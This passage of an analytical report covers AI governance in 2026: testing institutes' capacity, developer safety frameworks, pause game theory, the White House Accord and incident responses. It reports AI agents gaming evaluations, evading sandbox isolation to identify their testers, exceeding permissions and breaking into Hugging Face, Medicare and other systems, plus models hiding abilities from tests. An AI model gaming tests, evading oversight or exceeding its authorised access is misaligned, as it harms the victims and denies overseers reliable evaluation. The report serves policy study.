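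Security clearance rules narrow the pool of candidates further. Staff who judge whether a model could help to build a biological weapon may need to know secrets about how such weapons work. In the United States, background checks for top-secret work have often taken more than half a year, and by the time a new recruit could read the files, better models would be out. American clearances also normally require citizenship, and a large share of the country's AI researchers come from abroad. A government can let uncleared staff do the other tests, but then its experts on the model and its experts on the weapon may not be free to talk to each other.

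### Computing power

An AI agent completes a long task in many small steps, each of which costs money, so testers limit how much computing power it may use. The AI Security Institute found that raising this limit changed how capable an agent seemed and how difficult a task it could solve. A test with a low limit can therefore make a dangerous model look harmless, even though a hostile government with plenty of money could use more computing power than the testers allowed.

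If each attempt at a hard task uses $1,000 of computing, testing one model on 200 such tasks, with five attempts at each, costs $1 million, a tenth of CAISI's annual budget. A developer could provide the computing for free, but the tester would then depend on the developer for that as well.

AISI is in a much better position. It has priority access to a British computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, and it has written software that stops repeating a test once the answer is clear. Computing is also easier for a government to get than staff, because buying it doesn't require matching anyone's salary.

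### Tests that fall behind the models

Even good tests become less useful as AI models improve. In late 2023, models succeeded at fewer than 10% of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, and two years later they succeeded at about half. Once models pass nearly every task in a test, it can no longer show which of them is more dangerous, and someone has to write a harder one.

Building a test can take a long time. CAISSI and Scale AI, a company that builds tests, announced a partnership in February 2025. Their first test, DualChem, appeared in the autumn of 2026. It has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tried it on about 30 models, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still usually answered it. These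 findings are useful, but if METR's time horizon doubled every four months, it would have doubled at least four times while the partners were preparing the test.

A test also loses its value if models have been trained on the answers. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, which may include widely published tests. Scale keeps DualChem's data private for this reason. A government that uses only public tests may be measuring what a model has memorized rather than what it can do.

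Some models also behave in ways that spoil a test. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had found cheating in every one of its evaluations of hacking ability. In another experiment, AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer for running untrusted programs. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of a person operating it. An agent that can do this might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. AISI had to tighten its own security after agents in one of its tests acted against real people and organisations.

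Agents are also harder to evaluate. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. Testers who don't read every step could miss a serious mistake along the way. Software can help with the reading, and AISI has released a tool for it, but testers still need experts to judge what the software finds.

AISI also doesn't see how developers train their models. Its testers study the finished models from outside, and they can find dangerous behavior more easily than they can rule it out.

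### Who acts on a warning

If a test shows that a model can break into hospitals' computer systems, someone still has to protect the hospitals. In the United States, much of that job falls to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which warns organisations about software flaws and can order federal agencies to fix their own. CISA had about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 and lost roughly a third of them that year as the administration cut the federal workforce.

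CISA still acts quickly in an emergency. In October 2026 it gave federal agencies days to fix critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. But AI is making such flaws easier to find, so a smaller agency will have to issue more warnings. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that any collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's expertise.

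Britain, by contrast, has used frontier AI in two government trials to find more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in official systems. The October budget also included £40 million for a new unit to investigate and respond to AI agents that go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Nobody yet knows how well the unit will work.

### What budgets fail to measure

Comparing $10 million with £66 million understates what the American government knows. CAISI can draw on intelligence agencies and nuclear weapons laboratories that know far more about some of the dangers than AISI's staff do, and whose budgets aren't counted in its own. AISI's figure leaves out most of the value of the computers it can use, and AISI does much besides testing frontier models, such as running a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants.

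The number of models tested isn't a much better measure, because a quick check the day before a release counts the same as two months of work. It would be more useful to know how long testers had, whether the developer could have refused testing, and how often a serious finding delayed a release.

Secrecy makes it hard to find out whether governments are equipped to judge AI systems. Mint reports that AISI's staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements and that many privately want the government to intervene more. If they had found in August 2026 that an unreleased American model was too dangerous to sell, they could have told the developer and warned British ministers, but only the developer would have had a clear power to stop the release.

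## Whether AI developers can restrain themselves

Developers have the knowledge and power to hold back their own models without a new law. Governments mostly lack both, so some people have hoped that developers would govern themselves. Jade Leung made the case for this in a 2018 talk, years before she joined AISI.

### The case for letting developers lead

Leung thought governments were badly placed to make the first rules for AI. Lawmakers tend to write laws as if a technology won't change, and officials who don't understand it either restrict it out of fear or do too little too late. A national government also has no authority over much of a global industry. Companies see new abilities as they appear and already work across borders.

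She thought the pursuit of profit could lead companies to behave well, even if they were not kind, because clumsy regulation is expensive and they can avoid it by fixing problems first. Customers and employees can also punish a company that behaves badly, and every company needs a stable world to sell things in. One of her precedents was DNA synthesis, in which companies make genetic material to order. American firms voluntarily began checking orders for signs of misuse, and screening became US policy a couple of years after most of them had done so.

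That was a success, but the restraint probably cost the companies little, since a company that screens its orders can still fill nearly all of them. A developer that holds back its best model may have nothing as good to sell. Leung also admitted that some companies care a lot about such things while others "really just don't", and can get away with it. She wanted companies to lead but didn't think they could do everything themselves, because they can't pass laws and outsiders often have to check that they keep their promises.

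Anthropic's strategy depends on a similar hope, which Amodei (2026) calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, in return for safety standards he considers woefully inadequate.

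Fear hasn't been enough to stop the race either. Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote in a September post quoted by Common Dreams that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. If he is right, the people with the most power to slow down are generally the most worried, but they have mostly carried on.

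### How a safety framework works

Developers promise restraint in safety frameworks, which are made up of what Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place and will delay the model until they are ready.

Suppose the ability is guiding a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer tests each new model for it. A model below the threshold can go on sale with ordinary safeguards. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must make sure customers can't easily get this kind of help before the model goes on sale, for instance by adding filters that block dangerous answers. If the filters don't work, the developer must delay the release.

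People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does, which makes these commitments easier to adopt. By September 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks, and 16 companies had said they would write one. But nothing triggers the safeguards if the tests miss a dangerous ability, either because the model hides it or because the testers don't look hard enough.

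Someone inside the company must also be able to block a release. At OpenAI, a staff group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. Since 2024, a board committee has also been able to delay a release. Anthropic's early policies gave the decision to its chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". Neither arrangement gives an outsider a veto, and the executives who decide usually gain from a successful release.

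Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares the frameworks to the first version of a software product. Nuclear power companies regularly carry out extensive risk assessments, but he thinks it could easily take decades of research before AI developers can do the same. He would rather have developers publish imperfect rules now, try them and improve them. He suggests that critics worry less about the rules' lack of rigour and more about whether developers keep revising them and eventually answer the open questions. This is sensible advice for a young field, but the freedom to revise rules also lets developers change them when they become inconvenient.

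### Promises that developers rewrote

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, because its tests suggested the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had not fully kept its promise, because the policy then in force described the abilities that would require level 4 but lacked the promised detailed tests for warning signs.

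Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. The framework did affect the company's actions, since Claude Opus 4 had stronger protections than earlier models. But Anthropic dropped a promise to prepare for the next danger before it arrived.

The February 2026 change was much more serious. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for this is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But the leading American developers are usually close together, so the remaining promise may seldom apply, and it excludes the close race that worries people most.

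The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, grades developers on their safety practices. For its December 2025 AI Safety Index, independent experts judged eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and none of the other five got above a D. No company got above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI smarter than people.

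These grades are useful for comparing what companies disclose, but less useful for predicting what a company will do under pressure. The experts can't see most of what happens inside a company, and a better-written policy can raise a grade even if nobody follows it. In an overall grade, a good whistleblower policy can also make up for a missing safety plan. The December 2025 grades came before Anthropic's change of policy and the pauses of 2026.

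### What developers held back in 2026

Most of these pauses followed the July attack on Hugging Face or later incidents with AI agents. The pauses affected different stages of a model's development. A model first learns from an enormous amount of text and other data, in pre-training. Later, in reinforcement learning, developers reward it for completing tasks.

| Made public | Developer | What it held back | For how long |
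|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks |
| About 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
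| 28 September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of some new frontier models | Until its safeguards against misuse improve |

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is impressive because the model was only weeks from release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. But a model that exceeds its permissions is also a bad product, and OpenAI might have to pay for the damage, so it also had selfish reasons to shelve the model. Shelving a model that customers loved and only the safety team feared would be a harder test of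 the company's restraint.

OpenAI's August pause cost it less. The company restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

Amodei announced that Anthropic had "delayed pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks", according to the text reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Many headlines suggested that Anthropic had postponed a product, but a model needs much more work after pretraining begins before anyone can buy it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its safeguards weren't good enough by January. If so, Anthropic was acting before anything went wrong, whereas OpenAI's pauses were reactions.

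Anthropic seems to have used the delay to work on safety and security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others. It found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted groups of computers to make it harder for hackers to steal its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, for example, a six-week delay would use up half its lead.

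Outsiders still have trouble checking such claims. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are ready. The commentary accepts that the company delayed something. In its October filing for its stock market flotation, Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could get it into legal trouble. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

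Those shares may make the next pause harder. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion after its first day of trading but had fallen to around $1.3 trillion by the end of November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The shares rose on the morning of Amodei's announcement, so investors apparently did not mind a six-week delay, but they might react differently to a six-month one.

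### Why a pause that everyone wants can fail

Even two developers that both want to pause may end up racing. The payoffs below come from the milder version of the earlier simple model, in which neither developer gains by cheating. Each cell gives A's points and then B's, and the numbers are illustrative.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

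Both developers do best if both pause, but A has to decide without knowing what B will do. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will pause, pausing gives A an average of 2.4 points (60% of 4) and racing gives it 2.6 (60% of 3 plus 40% of 2). So A races, although it would much rather both paused. Pausing becomes the better choice only if A thinks the chance that B will pause is more than two-thirds.

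Coordinating a pause gets harder with more developers. Suppose there are five, and the pause fails if any one of them keeps racing. If A is 90% sure that each of the other four will pause, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all four pause is about 66% (0.9⁴). That is just below the two-thirds threshold, so A should race. Companies that trust one another quite well could therefore still fail to pause.

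An inspector whom A and B both trust could solve the problem in this version, without any need for punishment. A says it will pause if B does, B says the same, and the inspector confirms that both have stopped.

In the harsher version, where racing against a rival that has paused earns 5 points, trust is not enough, but inspections can still help if they catch cheating quickly. Suppose the pause lasts a year, the points are annual rates, and the honest developer resumes racing as soon as it discovers the cheating. A developer caught after one month of cheating earns 5 points a year for that month and 2 for the other eleven, an average of 2.25, compared with the 4 it would have earned by keeping to the pause. Cheating benefits a developer only if it goes undetected for more than eight months.

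This calculation depends on the honest developer being able to catch up. If AI were building better AI, a few months of secret work might give a developer that cheated a lasting lead, and discovering the cheating later would achieve little. Pauses are therefore probably easier to agree on before AI speeds up research than afterwards.

A law could also change the payoffs by adding a penalty. Cheating gains a developer one point, so to deter it, the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed one. The penalty has to exceed 2 points if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and 10 points if they catch one in ten. A government with few inspectors would therefore need very large fines, or the power to stop the training run.

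### Amodei's plan and what came of it

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a plan to "pace the frontier", that is, to slow AI progress enough for safety work to keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes its three parts. Each developer would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with China. Amodei believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

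The evaluators would provide the verification that the model requires by checking whether a company was doing what it claimed. The agreement between companies is harder to reach because American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Altman agreed with Amodei, promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay.

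Anthropic began to carry out its promise on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined information from METR's findings but can't block publication, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, so METR's terms look like a real concession.

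Anthropic compares giving independent researchers employee-level access to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that big banks get teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Mowshowitz thinks the pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI have not entirely held up in practice, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

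In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei added a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Amodei wants the law to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. If AI's abilities double every four months, as METR's time horizon has recently done, two weeks is about an eighth of the doubling time and 90 days is about three quarters.

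The difference between 14 days and 90 is roughly what the model would predict. Anthropic will accept a short wait on its own but wants a law before it accepts a long one, because its rivals could use the extra weeks to overtake it. Amodei now says "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He still rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

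### The White House Accord

The closest AI developers have come to a common agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

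The one-page accord commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use to detect dangerous knowledge, such as how to make chemical weapons, and to stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

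Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a court can't enforce it. The signatories did agree that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts this light approach with the president's June order, which set up voluntary government reviews of new models.

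The accord could still do some good. Meta and xAI have promised to let outsiders check their controls, and a board member who receives a written warning will find it harder to claim ignorance later. But the auditors assess whether controls work "as intended", and each company decides what its controls are meant to do, so a company with modest goals could pass an audit that a more ambitious one would fail. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also points out that there is no common auditor or single method of testing.

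None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or specifies when it must stop. The reports go to each company's own board, so a developer will learn little from them about whether its rivals are being careful. In terms of the two-company model, the accord does little to raise A's confidence in B and adds no penalty if B cheats.

Its implementation began on 3 December, when officials and the companies set deadlines for hiring auditors and reviewing compliance. CNA reports that by 31 December the companies must also announce how they will monitor whether their models access other systems in unexpected ways. They must put minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees aim to meet and review compliance by the same date, so some may be judging controls that have only just come into use.

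## How institutions performed in the incidents of 2026

Developers, testing institutes and governments all had to deal with incidents in 2026, so we can judge them by what they did. The useful measurements for each incident are how long people took to detect it, tell those who needed to know, and act. An institution can act within hours and still get it wrong, but one that hears of a break-in three months late has already failed at noticing, the first of the five steps.

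### A warning in the spring

The first test was fairly gentle because it began with a warning rather than a break-in. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it held back because of the model's hacking ability. AISI reported on the model six days later. At his confirmation hearing to chair the Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh told senators that the central bank had to be proactive about cyber risks from AI models, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. At the White House, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross helped lead the response, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

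The American government took longer to decide what it wanted from developers. Trump signed the order on pre-release reviews in June, about two months after the Mythos announcement, and officials finished the testing framework about two months after that. By then, roughly enough time had passed since the announcement for METR's time horizon to double at its recent pace. The framework is also voluntary, so it would not have stopped a less careful developer from selling a similar model immediately.

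The case still favours the adaptation position more than the other two, because banks and agencies began using AI models to search their own software for flaws without waiting for an attack. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said the Fed works "very closely" with the financial sector to understand how firms use AI to find and fix weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend almost exactly this. But Anthropic made the most important decision, to hold the model back, so the episode is weak evidence of what governments would do about a company that chose differently.

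### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software online, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

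The July dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from press coverage of it.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The agents begin the attack | 0 |
| 13 July | The attack ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | 9 |
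| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training | 38 |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, publish reports | 46 |
| 4 October | Trump creates a task force on AI | 85 |
| 15 October | The task force first meets | 96 |
| 2 December | The House Oversight Committee holds a hearing on AI hacks | 144 |

Hugging Face told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI traced it. OpenAI had designed the test, started the agents and kept the records, so it should have noticed first, but it didn't move to contain the agents until a week after the attack ended. The public accounts credit the two companies, and no government, with detecting and tracing the attack.

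It is also unclear whether anyone committed a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, requires intent to enter a computer without authorisation. Johnson (2026) points out in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that in many of the reported cases no human had asked the agent to break into anything. The employee who started the test may therefore have lacked the necessary intent, and a court can't convict software. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested amending the act to make developers criminally liable for what their agents do.

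Witnesses and members at the December hearing disagreed about how much new law was needed. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, said that the incidents "trace back to human decisions", because people designed the test environments, issued the passwords and started the runs. Courts could hold those people to a standard of reasonable care under existing laws. He and METR have said that companies deliberately lowered their technical guardrails during testing, which makes negligence easier to argue. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another nonprofit, wanted Congress to require testing before release, reports of serious incidents and access for independent evaluators.

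Chilson's approach could work for Hugging Face, which knows what happened to it and who did it, but a victim that doesn't know about a break-in can't sue. Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, wanted to find out where existing laws fall short before writing new ones, and warned that a regulation might take two or three years to develop and be obsolete by the time it arrived. But if new rules take that long, waiting to see where existing laws fail delays them further.

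The July attack supports the "no adults" position on detection. It also gave governments an early chance to respond forcefully, even if late. By early December, the American government had produced a task force, a voluntary accord and several bills that Congress had not passed.

### Break-ins that took months to surface

An AI system entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The Australian government received a report 84 days later, on 10 September. Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in to its own systems on 16 July, so for the last eight weeks of that period every AI developer had an obvious reason to search its own test records for similar incidents.

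Those 84 days combine the delay in discovering the entry with the delay in telling the government, and the two need different remedies. If the developer discovered the entry on day 2, a law like the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, with its 15-day limit for reports, would have informed the government by about day 17, provided that it covered the incident and the clock started at discovery. If the developer discovered the entry on day 80, the law would have made no difference, and only better monitoring would have helped.

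A long delay also makes it harder to find out what happened. If a portal's operator keeps detailed records for 90 days, a warning 84 days after the incident leaves less than a week to save the relevant ones. Until the operator has checked them, it can't be sure that nobody copied or changed anything.

The Medicare case was one of several incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The earliest incident therefore took at least three months to become public. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website during testing, according to MeriTalk (2026). By the December hearing, Johnson could list OpenAI,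 Anthropic, Google and Meta among the developers whose models had carried out hacks in the previous six months.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said of the visa incident that "we immediately told Anthropic" to help those affected and prevent a repeat. But the response was immediate only from when officials found out, and the applications had begun in May. Hugging Face, whose staff work with AI every day, had the shortest delay in any of these cases. A government department that runs a benefits or visa website is probably less likely to spot an agent and more dependent on the developer to tell it.

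These incidents are the year's best support for the "no adults" position, because the developers were slow to find out what their systems had done and the governments could not find out on their own.

### The November outages

On 12 November Microsoft's email and office services went down for about a day. The next afternoon the Federal Aviation Administration stopped all departing flights in the United States. Systems at JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines failed on 16 November. Apple's cloud services and the National Security Agency's classified network also went down that week. The AI researcher Rohit Krishnan calculated that this was probably the worst run of tech outages since August 2013, according to TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026).

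Many people suspected that hackers or a rogue AI had caused the outages. Officials denied from the start that an attack was to blame, and no public evidence has contradicted them. Another explanation soon caught on, which was that AI had made software flaws so easy to find that organisations were rushing out fixes, and the fixes were breaking things. Bank executives and the NSA reportedly told members of Congress this in private. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, traces the claim to three anonymous sources who spoke to The Washington Sun. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the same argument publicly.

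Microsoft's monthly update in October repaired about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If each repair had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a serious outage somewhere, a figure made up for illustration, the chance of at least one outage would be about 16% with 170 repairs and about 75% with 1,400. For any small risk per repair, eight times as many repairs bring roughly eight times as many expected failures. The risk of each repair may have risen too. Yuval Itzchakov, who runs technology at a security company, says in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026) that emergency fixes now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

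The organisations' own explanations fit this theory less well.

| Organisation | Explanation it gave | Did it mention security fixes? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | An old bug, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity | No |
| FAA | Cable and router work that overloaded older equipment | No |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | No |
| Apple | An internal update | Not specifically |
| NSA | Scheduled maintenance and security patches | Yes |

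The ground stop, the most visible failure, seems to have been unrelated to flaws that AI had found. Workers were replacing old copper wire with fibre-optic cable at an FAA facility in Arkansas, and the change flooded the network with data, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told the Senate on 2 December that somebody had misconfigured a router, MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* reports. The FAA had also just begun to introduce an AI tool for managing air traffic. The tool's maker denied any connection, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026).

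The number of large failures may not even have been unusually high. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about online services, received nearly six million American reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that it counted only three major outages over the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. Those 30 days followed Microsoft's record October update, so they should have been worse than usual if hurried patching alone could cause a wave of outages. However, Downdetector can't detect failures on classified networks, and it counts a nationwide failure and a smaller one as one outage each.

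Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Axios that the outages were cascading failures, which have happened for decades. In a cascading failure, one part of a system stops working and its traffic overloads other parts. Adam Segal, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing*, also thought the public evidence suggested that the events were unconnected, and described an indirect role for AI as speculation.

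Officials and their critics disagreed less than they seemed to. Clayton told a House committee on 18 November that the outages were separate and linked to maintenance and technical changes, but added that the rate of patching was increasing. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, replied that the outages were "not coincidences" because everyone was "frantically patching systems", according to *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026). They could both be right, since separate outages can share an underlying cause. Hurried patching may well have contributed to the NSA's outage, but the evidence that it caused the whole run is thin.

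The emergency responses were quick. The FAA's communications failure began at about 3:36 p.m., and the agency ordered a ground stop 18 minutes later, according to The Ritz Herald's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure* (2026). It reopened the airspace at 8:15 p.m., four hours and 39 minutes after the failure began. Airlines had cancelled about 5,000 flights by then, but the FAA had accounted for every plane. After the failure at JPMorgan Chase, the Treasury and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, were calling lenders within minutes, according to an anonymous source in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages*. The comptroller's office also planned to verify what the banks had told it. These agencies had clear powers, knew whom to call, and did not need a new law before they could act.

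Institutions were weak at fixing software flaws. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that detecting flaws had become dramatically better but correcting them had not sped up to match. Researchers had publicly disclosed about 100,000 software flaws in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4%. Organisations can't reliably predict which flaws attackers will use, so they rush repairs instead of fixing those flaws first and testing the other repairs properly.

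CISA could help set priorities, but cuts in 2025 left it much smaller. Members of both parties pressed Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin to hire more people. He said new technology allowed the agency to do its job, but did not name the technology. Moira Bergin, who works for the Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee, said governments underinvest in security because politicians like voters to see what they are paying for, and "you can't see it in a secure network". This is an example of Yudkowsky's first cause, in which a decision-maker gains little from doing the right thing.

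The outages support the adaptation position, at least for familiar emergencies in industries with established regulators. They are poor evidence of how the government would handle an AI that escaped its developer. But they could still affect AI law. Bergin said incoming Democrats felt they had to fix the problem "whatever the cause". If Congress blames AI for an outage caused by a badly configured router, it could pass a forceful law that would not prevent another ground stop.

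### The Super Intelligence Force

The main new body to come out of the year's events in Washington is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on 4 October with Clayton at its head. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) At its first meeting, on 15 October, it set up three committees, according to CNA:

- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, leads the committee on reporting and response.
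- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, leads the one on critical infrastructure.
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, leads the one on law enforcement and responsibility.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, is to lead a study of AI risks. The force has 120 days to report to the president on subjects including cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times. Accounts differ on whether the 120 days began when the force was created, which would make the report due on 1 February 2027, or when it first met, which would make it due on 12 February. Both dates are about seven months after the attack on Hugging Face.

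The force's work on incident reporting is the most relevant to the summer's failures. Michael's committee is to devise ways for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The force's charter also proposes examining whether the law should require such warnings. Clayton told an interviewer on 17 October that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat". He rejected the idea that an agent's independence excuses its maker, saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

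The principle is clear, but Clayton expects the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department to enforce it, and neither can rely on the main hacking law when nobody intended a break-in. A duty to warn the US government also would not, by itself, help a foreign victim. If an American developer's agent entered an Australian portal, the developer could report it to Michael's committee on the first day and the Australian government might still not hear about it for weeks.

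Democrats doubt that the force will achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only good publicity. The administration answers that candid talks with developers will keep it informed without holding back progress. Clayton has pointed to the risk-management methods of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to run, and the Federal Reserve. Both agencies talk to companies constantly, but they can also punish those that hide something.

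The force can write reporting procedures faster than Congress can pass a law, and developers may follow them while relations are good. But this approach depends heavily on who holds which job. Clayton was supposed to share the work on the voluntary accord with Cairncross, who was gone 35 days after the first meeting. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, who was Susie Wiles when the force began and is now Stephen Miller.

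### Why the cyber director lost his job

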